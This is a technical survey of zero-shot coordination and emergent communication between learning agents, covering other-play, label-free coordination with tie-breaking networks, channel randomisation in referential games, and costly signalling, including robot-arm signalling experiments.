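A referential game with a free channel has two kinds of symmetry. A permutation of the messages is a symmetry if it applies to both the messages the sender sends and those the receiver receives. A permutation of the targets is a symmetry if it also applies to the receiver's guesses and swaps only equally likely targets. With K equally likely targets and K messages, there are K! symmetries of each kind, which combine to give K! · K! symmetries.

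### Why the other-play score is a cross-play score

Other-play looks for the protocol that maximises

J_OP(π1, π2) = E[J(π1, φ(π2))],

where φ is equally likely to be any symmetry of the game. Only one agent is relabelled in this formula, but the result is the same as if both agents had chosen their labels independently. To see why, let ψ be a second random symmetry. The proof has three steps:

E[J(π1, φ(π2))] = E[J(ψ(π1), ψ(φ(π2)))]

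= E[J(ψ(π1), χ(π2))]

= J(π1^Φ, π2^Φ).

The first step applies ψ to both agents. A symmetry leaves the rules unchanged, so two agents relabelled in the same way score the same as before.

The second step replaces the combination of φ and ψ with a single symmetry χ. For any fixed ψ, each symmetry is the combination of ψ with exactly one φ. So if φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, χ is too, whatever ψ is. This makes χ independent of ψ.

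In the last line, π1^Φ is an agent that picks a random symmetry before the game starts and then follows π1 relabelled by that symmetry, and π2^Φ does the same with π2. The two agents pick independently, so their expected score is the average over all pairs of ψ and χ.

In the lever game, a protocol in which both agents pull lever 3 has a self-play score of 1. A random relabelling is equally likely to map lever 3 to any of the nine levers with reward 1, so two independently relabelled copies of the protocol match one time in nine, which gives an other-play score of 1/9. Relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever unchanged, so the protocol in which both agents pull it scores 0.9 in both self-play and other-play.

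A learning rule that can't use labels must produce all relabellings of a protocol equally often. If its runs always end with some relabelling of the same protocol, its expected cross-play score equals that protocol's J_OP, and other-play picks the protocol with the highest J_OP. Hu and colleagues conclude that other-play is the best possible "meta-equilibrium", a choice of learning rules where neither designer gains by changing only their own. Treutlein and colleagues noticed that the argument assumes all of other-play's best protocols are relabellings of one another. When two unrelated protocols tie for best, different runs can still learn incompatible ones, which happens in some games with several rounds.

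Other-play also needs the right set of relabellings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) considers the two extremes. If the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is just self-play. If it contains every rearrangement of policies, the agent learns to respond to a random partner, and in the lever game it would go back to the levers with a reward of 1. A set could also leave one favoured policy unchanged and shuffle all the others, so that every run would find the favoured policy. Muglich and colleagues rule this out because the designers would have to tailor the set to one game, which would amount to agreeing on a protocol in advance.

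*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that the true symmetries limit what other-play can achieve, since even these may be too few. Muglich and colleagues describe a game in which two agents can coordinate on either of two actions for the same total reward, but one action gives the reward at the first step and the other at the second. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap isn't a symmetry, and other-play does nothing to prevent the agents from choosing different actions, as agents from two self-play runs easily could.

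### Training with separate labels

Other-play training changes how the agents see the game but leaves the learning algorithm alone. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry of the game for each agent separately and uses it to relabel that agent's observations. It translates the agent's actions back before computing the reward. Both agents then learn from the shared reward, as in self-play.

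Suppose both agents have learned to pull "lever 3". In one episode, that name may mean the seventh real lever for one agent and the second real lever for the other, so they earn nothing. Over many episodes, they match one time in nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its name in every relabelling, so two agents who choose it always match. Relabelling only one agent would give the same average score, by the proof above.

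The agents may still fail to find the best protocol. In the lever game, the 0.9 lever becomes the better choice only when the partner already pulls it more than 11% of the time. If both agents start out uniform, at 10%, following the gradient moves them away from that lever, and they end up spread over the other nine, where they match one time in nine. Hu and colleagues report that their agents reached the 0.9 lever, so this failure is not inevitable. But a poor cross-play score after other-play training could come from either the optimisation or the objective.

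The designer must also know the symmetries beforehand, and finding them in a large game is hard. Bullard and colleagues later tried to learn them from the results of self-play. Forkel and colleagues avoid the need to know the symmetries by using entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour during training. They prove that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of gradient training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that no symmetry of the game changes this policy. After training, each agent takes its most likely action. In their three-action game, the runs chose action 1 or 2 until the weight on the bonus passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, after which they all chose action 3.

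Such a policy treats interchangeable options alike, but it may not be the best policy that does. In the lever game, a large bonus keeps both agents close to random. With a nearly random partner, the levers worth 1 are slightly better than the 0.9 lever, so each of them becomes slightly more likely to be chosen. When the agents then take their most likely action, they again choose among nine levers, with an expected score of 0.11. Forkel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove it for a small game of their own. Other-play requires more knowledge of the game, but its objective correctly ranks the 0.9 lever first.

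### Other-play on a free channel

In the game with two equally likely targets and two free messages, a pair succeeds with probability (1 + ab)/2, where a measures how much the sender's message depends on the target and b how much the receiver's guess depends on the message. The game has four symmetries. One changes nothing, one swaps the messages, one swaps the targets and one does both. Swapping either the messages or the targets turns b into −b, while swapping both leaves it as it was. Half of the relabelled receivers therefore have b and half have −b:

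J_OP = ½ · (1 + ab)/2 + ½ · (1 − ab)/2 = ½.

The product ab cancels, so every protocol has the same other-play score, from a perfect code to a sender that always sends the same message. Other-play does not penalise communication here, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so it gives agents that start without a code no reason to learn one. The self-play gradient is zero only where neither agent uses the messages.

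During training, the two agents have separate labels, so when the sender sends message 1, the receiver gets message 1 or message 2 with equal probability. No code can tell the receiver the target under these conditions. According to Bullard and colleagues, the receiver under other-play has to identify the target from the class of interchangeable messages that the message belongs to. On a free channel, all messages belong to the same class, so the class gives no information about the target.

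When one target is more common, some policies do score higher than others under other-play. If target 1 comes up 70% of the time, swapping the targets is no longer a symmetry, but swapping the messages still is. The receiver's best policy under other-play is then to ignore the message and guess target 1, which succeeds 70% of the time with any sender. Pairing agents from different self-play runs succeeds only 50% of the time on average, even though each run learned a perfect code.

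In practice, agents can do worse than always guessing the most common target. Bullard and colleagues' other-play agents scored 0.27, while that constant guess would have scored 0.44. One possible reason is that a receiver rewarded for accurate probabilities learns to output how common each target is. If it then samples its guess from those probabilities, it is right about 28% of the time.

Learning no code on a free channel is not a defect in other-play, given its assumptions. Without shared labels, no learning rule can beat the best guess made without a message, so an algorithm that did better in the two-message game would have to be using labels in some way. A designer might still dislike the result, because the agents could communicate perfectly if they had any means of settling on one of the two codes, but that is an objection to the assumption that they have none.

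### Focal points

People can often settle on the same option without communicating, even when several are equally good. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend in New York City if you had lost each other and couldn't communicate. Many places would do equally well, but some are more prominent, and each person can expect the other to think of them. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. An option's prominence comes from what people know about it and doesn't affect the payoffs.

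Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show how much the appearance of the options can help players coordinate. Suppose two players must choose the same object out of four, each worth $12. If the objects look alike, the players match a quarter of the time. If one looks different from the other three, both can choose the odd one, even if they have never seen such objects before. If there are two objects of each kind, the counts no longer distinguish the kinds, so the players need a shared sense of which kind comes first, as most people would put heads before tails. This lets them narrow the choice to two objects and match half the time instead of a quarter.

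Two designers could use the same idea to choose a code. If they agree on which target and which message are more prominent, they can use the prominent message for the prominent target. This helps even if designers do not always agree. If 90% of designers would choose one code and the rest the opposite one, two designers picked at random would have matching codes with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 when all labels are meaningless.

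The no-labels assumption excludes all of this. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as the special case of Schelling's problem in which the agents share no features from outside the game. The 0.9 lever still stands out, because its reward is visible under any labels. The assumption seems reasonable for networks that learn from scratch, since message 3 is only a position in a list. It is much less natural for people, or for language models that read a description of the game. But a shared description doesn't guarantee agreement. Hayler and colleagues built a game in which the wording points to one choice and the payoffs to another, and the strategies that language models wrote for it did not consistently follow either.

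Agents without shared labels can still acquire a focal point if they meet more than once. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players who repeat a coordination game without knowing which of several equally good solutions their partner will choose. Once their choices happen to match, they have a precedent and can keep coordinating by repeating it.

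## Games with several rounds: agreeing on a code during the encounter

Two strangers who meet for several rounds can use a lucky match as a precedent, like the players that Haller and Crawford studied. Once they have matched on one of two identical levers, both can tell "the lever we pulled" from "the other lever", even if they name the levers differently. But a precedent helps only if both agents draw the same conclusion from it, and other-play doesn't guarantee that they will.

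### Two levers, two rounds

Treutlein and colleagues use the two-stage lever game to demonstrate the problem. Two agents each pull one of two levers, see what the other pulled, and pull again. In each round they score 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A self-play pair can score the maximum of 2 by always pulling lever 1 or always pulling lever 2. If training runs split evenly between these two solutions, agents from different runs average 0, the same as agents that pull at random.

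Other-play maximises the average score when a random symmetry relabels each agent. Nothing distinguishes the levers in the first round, so each agent effectively pulls each with probability ½. The second round depends on what happened in the first.

After a mismatch, the agents match only if exactly one of them switches levers. The agents are interchangeable too, so both must repeat their first pull with the same probability p. Their expected reward in the second round is then

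2p(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²] = −(1 − 2p)²,

which is at most 0, when p = ½.

After a match, both agents can repeat their first pull, or both can switch to the other lever. Either plan guarantees another match, so both plans have the same other-play score:

J_OP = ½ · (1 + 1) + ½ · (−1 + 0) = ½.

No protocol does better under other-play. But if one agent repeats after a match and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the score is ½ · (1 − 1) + ½ · (−1 + 0) = −½:

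| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If a fraction q of runs learn to repeat, the expected cross-play score is ½(2q − 1)², which is 0 for an even split. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs with other-play, and 51% learned one plan and 49% the other. A learning rule that produces both plans equally often maximises the other-play objective, but its agents do no better with partners from other runs than agents that pull levers at random.

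### How long the labels last

Agents can use a precedent only because each agent's labels stay fixed throughout the encounter. If the training program drew new labels before the second round, neither agent could recognise the lever they had matched on, and the second round would be as hard as the first.

An older theory of how players should choose among equilibria, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, has much the same effect. The version that Treutlein and colleagues examine treats each decision after each possible history as belonging to a separate player, and a symmetry can rename each of these players' options independently. Agents must therefore pull at random in every round. They also could never learn what each other's messages mean, because a message in one round would have no connection to the same message in the next.

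Harsanyi and Selten's theory therefore allows too many symmetries for agents to build on a precedent. Other-play allows too few, because no symmetry of the game turns "repeat" into "switch", and the two plans remain separate solutions. Treutlein and colleagues hope for a definition in between. Muglich and colleagues later tried a broader class of relabellings, which only have to preserve the expected score of policies, but they acknowledge that agents can still fail to coordinate in a game with two levers.

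The tie between "repeat" and "switch" arises because there are exactly two levers. Treutlein and colleagues also consider ten. After a match, the other nine levers look alike, so the agents can't both switch to the same one, and repeating is the only best plan. The case of three levers is easy to work out in the same way:

| Levers | After a match | After a mismatch | Best other-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
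| 2 | both repeat, or both switch | pull at random | 0.5 |
| 3 | both repeat | both pull the third lever | 0.67 |
| 10 | both repeat | choose at random between the two levers already pulled | −0.7 |

With three levers, a first-round match is less likely than with two, but a mismatch leaves exactly one lever unpulled. Both agents can identify it, so they always match in the second round. The extra lever raises the score and removes the tie.

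### The label-free coordination problem

Treutlein and colleagues also use the label-free coordination game to establish what the best learning rule could achieve. The players in this game are the designers, and their strategies are learning rules. Each designer trains on a randomly relabelled copy of D, the game that the agents will eventually play. In each copy, the states, actions and observations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

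An isomorphism is a one-to-one renaming that turns one version of a game into another without changing the rules, and a symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself. For example, swapping the numbers of agent 2's levers but not agent 1's in the two-stage lever game gives a version where the agents score when they pull levers with different numbers.

Before pairing the agents, the tester uses random isomorphisms f1 and f2 to translate the two designers' protocols back into D. If both designers use the learning rule L, their payoff is

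U(L) = E[J(f1(π1), f2(π2′))],

where π1 and π2′ come from separate runs of L on separate versions of the game. The label-free coordination problem is to find the rule L with the highest U(L).

The payoff can't exceed the best other-play score. The two agents in the test form a protocol, even though nobody trained them together. The random translations have removed any dependence on names, so relabelling this protocol again would not change its score, and that score is therefore also an other-play score. In the two-stage lever game, the limit is 0.5, and designers reach it only if they all end up with the same plan.

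Designers can choose compatible protocols by agreeing on a tie-breaking function, which assigns a number to every protocol. The function must give relabelled versions of a protocol the same number. Among the best protocols under other-play, only one protocol and its relabelled versions may have the highest number. Each designer trains with other-play and keeps the protocol with the highest number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this rule solves the label-free coordination problem for any game, and that it is a Nash equilibrium for all designers to use it.

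### Breaking ties with a random network

In their experiments, the tie-breaking function is a neural network with random weights that nobody trains. All designers set its weights with the same seed. Each designer then trains several candidate protocols with other-play and scores each candidate in three steps:

1. Play 2,048 episodes, relabelling both agents at random each time.
2. Rewrite each episode without the original names, so that the first lever to appear becomes 0 and the next new lever becomes 1.
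3. Feed the rewritten episodes to the network, which returns a number for each, and average the results over all episodes and over both ways of ordering the agents.

The designer keeps the candidate with the highest average. In the two-stage lever game, agents that repeat their choice after matching produce the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, while agents that switch produce 0, 0, 1, 1, whichever lever they started with. The network gives these sequences different numbers, so designers with the same seed prefer the same plan. Treutlein and colleagues compare these numbers to the output of a hash function, which gives items distinctive but arbitrary keys.

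They also tested the method on the asymmetric lever game, which has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents score 1 for matching on lever 1 or lever 2 and −1 for anything else. In the third, they score 1 if agent 1 pulls lever 3, whatever agent 2 does. The third round distinguishes the agents, so after a mismatch in the first round, a pair can rely on one particular agent to switch. The best other-play score is 2, with an average of 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others.

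Four plans reach that score, because a pair can repeat or switch after a match, and either agent 1 or agent 2 can switch after a mismatch. Partners whose plans differ on one of these points average 1, and partners whose plans differ on both average 0.

For each game, the researchers trained 320 protocols and divided them into ten groups of 32, with each group standing in for one designer's candidates. They repeated the selection with 20 different seeds for the tie-breaking network. The average cross-play scores were:

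| Candidates per designer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lever game (best possible 0.5) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric lever game (best possible 2) | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

With one candidate there is nothing to choose from, so the first column shows plain other-play. More candidates help because a designer can select the preferred plan only if at least one run has found it. In the two-stage game, where each plan appears in about half the runs, a designer misses the preferred plan a quarter of the time with two candidates and about one time in 256 with eight. The asymmetric game needs more candidates because it has four plans, the rarest of which appeared in only 16% of runs.

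### An optimal solution to the wrong problem

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider their solution unsatisfactory. Repeating a pull that has just worked seems more reasonable to them, but only 4 of the 20 random networks favoured it. With the other 16, all designers would train agents that abandon a lever as soon as they have matched on it. These agents would score just as well with each other because they share an arbitrary convention that their designers agreed on through a seed, but zero-shot coordination was meant to do without such agreements.

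The researchers accept that a shared tie-breaking function could be useful where a central authority can recommend one to everybody. Some functions seem less arbitrary than a random network. For example, a function could rank plans higher if they are simpler, or if an agent's actions correlate more strongly, and either criterion could justify repeating after a match. Another option is to choose the plan that training finds most often. This could work in the asymmetric game, where 44% of runs learned the most common plan, but not in the two-stage game, where the split was too close to even.

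Their other objection is that sometimes none of the best protocols is sensible. In the asymmetric game, every plan that scores 2 requires one particular agent to switch after a mismatch, and they see no good reason for it to be agent 1 rather than agent 2. They would prefer agents that pull at random after a mismatch and repeat after a match. Such agents average 1.5, less than 2 but more than the 1 that strangers would average if their runs were evenly divided among the four plans. Other-play never learns this safer protocol because the protocol's own score is lower, and tie-breaking can only select protocols that other-play produces. No optimal solution to the label-free problem could learn it either.

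Because of these objections, the researchers revised the problem to let designers share high-level ideas but not details such as a seed. Each designer implements the algorithm independently and trains an agent on a randomly drawn environment. The algorithm has to work across a range of environments, so it can't depend on a convention made for one of them.

This version is hard to formalise. Random renaming gives "no shared labels" an exact meaning, but no comparable operation removes the details of an algorithm and leaves its ideas. "Break ties with a network whose seed is 7" and "break ties in favour of what has just worked" are both short instructions that define a tie-breaking function. The revised statement should forbid the first and probably allow the second, because independent designers might come up with the second. However, we cannot tell from the game's description whether they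 would.

Researchers can still test how much implementation details matter. Wolski and colleagues did this by pairing other-play agents across different implementations of the same base algorithm. They also noticed that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values, so a test with few seeds can miss some outcomes.

### A referential game that starts with naming

In the lever games, one lucky match serves as the precedent. A referential game can give agents a more reliable start by letting the sender name the targets first. Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, built such a game with three targets and five symbols. It has two phases:

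- In the establishment phase, both agents see the three targets one at a time, and the sender sends a symbol with each.
- In the utilisation phase, only the sender sees the target. It sends one more symbol, and the receiver has to identify the target.

Both agents are neural networks with a memory that lasts for the episode, so a receiver can learn the sender's code during the first phase and use it in the second, even if it has never seen that code before.

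Ordinary self-play doesn't teach agents to agree on a code during the encounter. A pair can settle on one code during training and use it in every episode, which makes the naming phase unnecessary. Cope and Schoots trained six agents this way, each learning both roles. All six played perfectly with their training partners. In 30 pairings with agents from other runs, which Cope and Schoots call stranger encounters, they averaged 0.39, with a spread of 0.32. A blind guess would be right a third of the time.

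An earlier version of the work, Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, defines what it means to establish a code within an episode. Suppose a receiver sees a target o together with a message m, and later receives m again. Let z be the state of its memory just before the second message and z′ the state just after. The agents have established a code for o and m if

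I(z′; o) − I(z; o) > 0

and this increase depends on both messages. In other words, hearing the symbol again brings the earlier target back to mind. A receiver with a fixed code may respond to the final message just as accurately, but its response doesn't depend on the earlier naming.

### Permuting the channel and mutating messages

Cope and Schoots tried two ways of making fixed codes fail during training.

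Channel permutation randomly rearranges the five symbols at the start of each episode and applies the same rearrangement to every message in that episode. If the sender's symbol 2 arrives as symbol 5 during naming, it also arrives as symbol 5 in the final message. The sender can keep the same code in every episode, but the receiver sees a different one each time and has to learn it from the naming phase. Training needs only the usual penalty for wrong guesses, with no special reward for learning the code.

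The 2021 version points out that permuting all the symbols is a form of other-play. Doing this on a free channel with a single message makes communication impossible. With several rounds, it makes only a code fixed in advance useless, because the relabelling lasts long enough for the receiver to work it out.

Message mutation changes individual symbols instead. With some probability, the program replaces a symbol with a random one that neither agent has sent yet in that episode. If the sender names a target with symbol 2 but the receiver gets symbol 4, the sender has to notice the change and use 4 for that target later. Both agents therefore have to adapt, whereas with permutation only the receiver does.

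Mutation also needs a different training loss, with three parts. The first penalises the receiver for guessing any target other than the one the naming phase associated with the final symbol. The second penalises the sender for departing from the names already given, and the third penalises the sender for giving several targets the same name.

After training, Cope and Schoots removed all randomisation and tested the agents with partners they had not trained with. They also paired each agent with a scripted sender that used a random code. In tests of a receiver, the script sent every message. In tests of a sender, the script named the targets first and the agent sent the final message. In the table, 1 means perfect adaptation and 0 means none. The column on distinct names shows 1 if a sender gives each target its own symbol and 0.33 if it uses one symbol for all three.

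| Training | Receiver adapts | Sender adapts | Distinct names | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Permutation of all five symbols | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mutation, probability 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The permutation result comes from six agents and 30 stranger encounters, as in the baseline. For mutation, Cope and Schoots tried 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, but used only three agents and six stranger encounters for each. The difference between 0.96 and 0.98 is well within the spread of the scores, and the best probability may differ in another game.

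With a mutation probability of 0, the agents did worse with strangers than at any other setting, so the special loss isn't enough by itself. With constant mutation, the agents adapted perfectly to a scripted sender but could not invent a good code. During training, the program had replaced every name with an unused symbol, so the names were distinct whatever the sender did. Without these replacements, the senders used nearly the same symbol for everything.

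Permutation avoids this trade-off, and the designer doesn't have to tell the agents which part of the episode is for naming. But it made training harder. With all five symbols permuted, training took about 150 epochs of 50 steps each, and Cope and Schoots had to adjust the randomness of the channel gradually to get reliable results. Permuting only two of the symbols improved scores with strangers somewhat, but the scores varied widely.

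The zero for senders trained with permutation means that they kept to their own code even after another sender had named the targets differently. This is harmless here because the same agent does all the naming and sends the final message. It would matter more in a conversation, where agents taking turns might end up using a different code in each direction.

### What strangers must still share

Cope and Schoots's agents need to share a way of setting up a code, though they don't need to share the code itself in advance. Suppose a sender names targets A, B and C with symbols 4, 1 and 5. The obvious way to refer to A later is to send 4 again. But a pair could also learn to send the symbol of the next target on the list, so that 1 means A, 5 means B and 4 means C. Permuting the channel would not disrupt this plan, and the pair would still get a score of 1. But an agent following the plan would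 fail on every target with a partner that reuses names in the obvious way.

Three targets allow six such plans, one for each way of matching the original names to the final messages. All six are equally good under channel permutation, as "repeat" and "switch" are under other-play in the lever game. If runs were spread evenly over the six, agents from different runs would succeed together only a third of the time. The measured score of 0.96 means that nearly all runs found compatible plans, even though the objective didn't require it. Sending the same symbol for the same target at every step is probably easiest for the networks to learn, because they then don't have to track the phase. The lever game has no comparable shortcut, and its runs split almost evenly between "repeat" and "switch".

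With message mutation, the designers build the convention into the loss, which rewards the agents for reusing the names they have established. Training without mutation could produce a different convention. With one version of the network, the sender always sent the same sequence of symbols during naming, whatever order the targets appeared in. Each symbol then stood for a position in the sequence, and the sender used the final message to tell the receiver which position to recall. The agents adapted to each episode, but they failed with strangers because they had fixed the order of the symbols during training. Whether this happened depended on a single detail of the network's first layer. Once Cope and Schoots added randomisation, the symbols stood for targets again.

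*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) argues that people can learn a new convention only if they already share one at a higher level. Goyal and Janssen object to Haller and Crawford's argument that players who have matched once can keep coordinating, either by repeating their actions or by alternating between the two solutions. Both plans are optimal for the pair, but each player chooses alone, so one may repeat while the other alternates. More experience doesn't remove this ambiguity, because any finite record of play fits infinitely many patterns, which imply different next moves.

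Such a higher-level convention can be much simpler than a code. There are 60 ways to give three targets different names from five symbols, but "keep using the name you gave" works for all of them. Agents also need a training method that lets them use what happened earlier in the encounter. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains that agents trained with off-belief learning, another method for coordinating with strangers, interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had taken them. The method therefore neglects conventions that the agents form in play. All the strangers in Cope and Schoots's tests had the same kind of network and the same training, which makes them more likely to reuse names in the same way. Their experiment didn't test whether agents built by different designers would do so too.

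## Messages that cost energy

Agents that meet for several rounds can build a code from their shared history. Agents that exchange a single message need something in the game itself to point them to the same code, and interchangeable messages that take no energy to send don't provide it. A robot that communicates by moving its arm, however, uses more energy for some movements than for others. If both agents use the same amount of energy for each message and know which targets are common, both have a reason to use the low-energy messages for the common targets.

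### Two codes with different prices

In the game with two targets and two messages, let target 1 come up with probability p, where p is at least ½. Message 1 is free and message 2 costs c. The score is now the success rate minus the average cost of the messages. Both perfect codes succeed every time, so only the cost separates them:

| Code | Average cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free message for the commoner target | (1 − p)c | 1 − (1 − p)c |
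| Costly message for the commoner target | pc | 1 − pc |

The scores differ by (2p − 1)c. If c = 0, neither message takes energy, so the codes score the same. They also score the same if p = ½, because each code then uses the energy-consuming message half the time. The scores therefore differ only when the messages take unequal energy and p is not ½. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, works through an example with p = 0.75 and c = 0.1, where the codes score 0.975 and 0.925.

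We can also see this from the game's symmetries:

| | Equally common targets | One target commoner |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | can swap messages, targets or both | can swap messages |
| One costly message | can swap targets | no swap possible |

The messages can't be swapped if they use different amounts of energy, nor can the targets if they occur with different frequencies. Either swap alone turns one perfect code into the other, so the two codes are equally good unless both swaps are ruled out. Other-play then has nothing to relabel, so it is the same as self-play, and both objectives have a single best code.

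The argument extends to more targets. Suppose a code uses message m for target g and message m′ for target g′. Exchanging the two messages raises the average cost by

[p(g) − p(g′)] · [c(m′) − c(m)],

which is positive whenever g is the commoner target and m the cheaper message. If there are no ties in frequency or cost, the best perfect code gives the cheapest message to the commonest target, the next cheapest to the next commonest, and so on. Two designers can work this out from the rankings alone, whatever names they use for the messages.

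Linguists call the same pattern Horn's division of pragmatic labour. Speakers use simple expressions for ordinary meanings and more elaborate ones for unusual meanings. "Kill" suggests a typical killing, while "cause to die" suggests something less conventional. In *Signalling Games Select Horn Strategies*, van Rooy discusses an example in which two meanings have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and using a complex expression halves the reward for success. The code that follows Horn's rule scores 0.9 and the reverse code scores 0.6, but both are equilibria. van Rooy points out that picking the equilibrium with the higher score seems natural but isn't a standard rule in game theory. It also leaves open how the players would reach that equilibrium.

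### Why the better code may not win

When one message costs energy and the other is free, one code scores higher than the other, but the lower-scoring code can still be stable. In that code, the agents use the costly message for the more common target. A sender that switches to the free message for that target saves c but loses the 1 point for a correct guess, because the receiver takes the free message to mean the rare target. As long as c is less than 1, neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

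Cost also creates another place for training to end. Let b again measure how much the receiver's guess depends on the message, from 1 for the better code to −1 for the worse one. The sender's best choices are:

| Receiver's response b | Best message for the common target | Best message for the rare target |
|---|---|---|
| above c | free | costly |
| between −c and c | free | free |
| below −c | costly | free |

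At the start of training, the receiver usually responds only weakly to the messages, so b is near zero. The sender then does best by sending the free message for every target, so the receiver can't learn what the costly message could mean. The pair can settle into this silence, with the receiver always guessing the common target. In Jäger's example, silence scores 0.75 and is stable as long as the receiver would interpret the costly message as the rare target less than 10% of the time.

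Raising the energy penalty c per message widens the range of b that leads to silence. It can also make the worse code score lower than silence. With p = 0.75 and c = 0.5, the better code scores 0.875, silence scores 0.75 and the worse code scores 0.625. Learning can still stop at the worse code, because neither agent can improve the score by changing alone.

In *Evolutionary Stability of Games with Costly Signaling*, Jäger shows that natural selection doesn't reliably solve the problem either. He proves that under replicator dynamics, a sizeable set of starting points leads to equilibria where the players communicate less than they could. He accepts that the claim in van Rooy's title may hold for the random dynamics van Rooy used, but it fails for this deterministic model.

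### Ten messages with ten different costs

Bullard and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by adding an energy penalty to their game with ten messages and five targets, which they call intents. Each message had its own energy cost, and the costs rose in equal steps. The Zipf distribution gave the intents frequencies of about 44%, 22%, 14%, 11% and 9%. Five pairs trained with the penalty did much better with strangers than the five pairs on the free channel:

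| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Without energy penalty | 0.97 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| With energy penalty | 0.97 | 0.58 ± 0.22 |

The penalty makes no apparent difference to self-play scores, but in cross-play it raises scores from well below 0.44, which a receiver could get by always guessing the most common intent, to somewhat above it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only five pairs per condition and their scores varied widely.

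This game has a single best code, so perfect optimisation would have brought cross-play close to 0.97. The shortfall comes from training runs that stopped at other codes. By the exchange formula, if two messages are next to each other in energy use, exchanging them raises average energy use by about 0.22 of a step when they stand for the two most common intents, but by only 0.02 when they stand for the two rarest. Runs are therefore likely to put the rare intents in the wrong order, because they lose very little by it, but every such mistake confuses a partner from another run.

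### Signalling with a robot arm

The main experiment in the same paper replaced the ten messages with movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm had four joints, each able to rotate in three dimensions. The sender network received an intent, such as "yes", "no" or "come here", and chose how fast to turn each joint at each of five time steps. A physics model calculated the resulting movement. The receiver network saw the positions and speeds of the joints throughout the movement and assigned a probability to each intent.

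The pair's loss penalised the receiver for giving the true intent a low probability. It also penalised torque, which the researchers calculated from the change in each joint's speed between time steps. Since the physics model was differentiable, training could trace the receiver's errors back through the movement to the sender's choices. The researchers also added random noise to the movements. Without it, a pair could have distinguished intents by differences too small for anyone else to see.

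With ten intents, all pairs learned to communicate almost perfectly, with or without the energy penalty. Receivers could not reliably understand senders from other pairs in any training condition. The penalty slowed training but cut energy use by several orders of magnitude.

Bullard and colleagues then asked whether the senders had anything in common that a newcomer could learn. They froze a population of ten senders, trained a new receiver, the outside observer, on the movements of eight of them, and tested it on the other two. This is easier than zero-shot coordination because the observer learns from labelled examples from other senders. It resembles training a best response to a known population, except that the test senders are new.

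The researchers varied what the receivers saw. The original receiver, the one that trained with the sender, saw either the whole movement or only a number for the energy it used. The outside observer likewise saw either the movement or the energy. Some senders also went through pretraining, in which they learned to use little energy for every intent before they learned to communicate. The table gives the observer's success rate with the two test senders:

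| Intents | Always guessing the commonest | Pretraining | Original receiver saw movement; observer sees movement | Original receiver saw movement; observer sees energy | Original receiver saw energy; observer sees movement | Original receiver saw energy; observer sees energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | no | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.67 | yes | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.999 |
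| 5 | 0.44 | no | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.44 | yes | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.34 | no | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.34 | yes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

An observer that saw the movement usually did no better than constant guessing, while one that saw the energy always did better. The energy can be calculated from the movement, so the observer's problem was finding it among many irrelevant features. Two senders can use similar amounts of energy for "yes" while moving their arms quite differently, so an observer that learns the shapes of eight senders' movements may learn little about a ninth.

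Even with the energy values, performance fell as the number of intents grew. When senders had no pretraining and their original receivers saw the movement, the observer closed about 91% of the gap between constant guessing and perfect success with two intents, 57% with five and 41% with ten. Bullard and colleagues found that the most common intent nearly always kept the lowest energy, while the rarer intents often swapped energy ranks during training and could end up in the wrong order.

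Changing that order is difficult because energy values lie on a line. For two intents to swap places, their values have to pass each other, and a receiver that sees only energy can't tell them apart while they overlap. A receiver that sees the whole movement can still distinguish them by shape. A bad order may therefore be harder to correct when the receiver sees only energy. This could explain why, with five intents and no pretraining, the observer scored 0.76 with senders whose original receivers had seen the movement and only 0.60 with senders whose original receivers had seen the energy.

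Pretraining was meant to help by starting all intents at similar energy levels, but its results were mixed. With ten intents, it raised the score of an observer watching the movements from 0.30 to 0.56, but with five, it only brought the observer up to the level of constant guessing. The paper's introduction attributes the score of 0.61 for ten intents to pretraining, but its results list that score for senders without pretraining. Each population had two test senders, so small differences in the table may mean little.

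### Messages that cost the same

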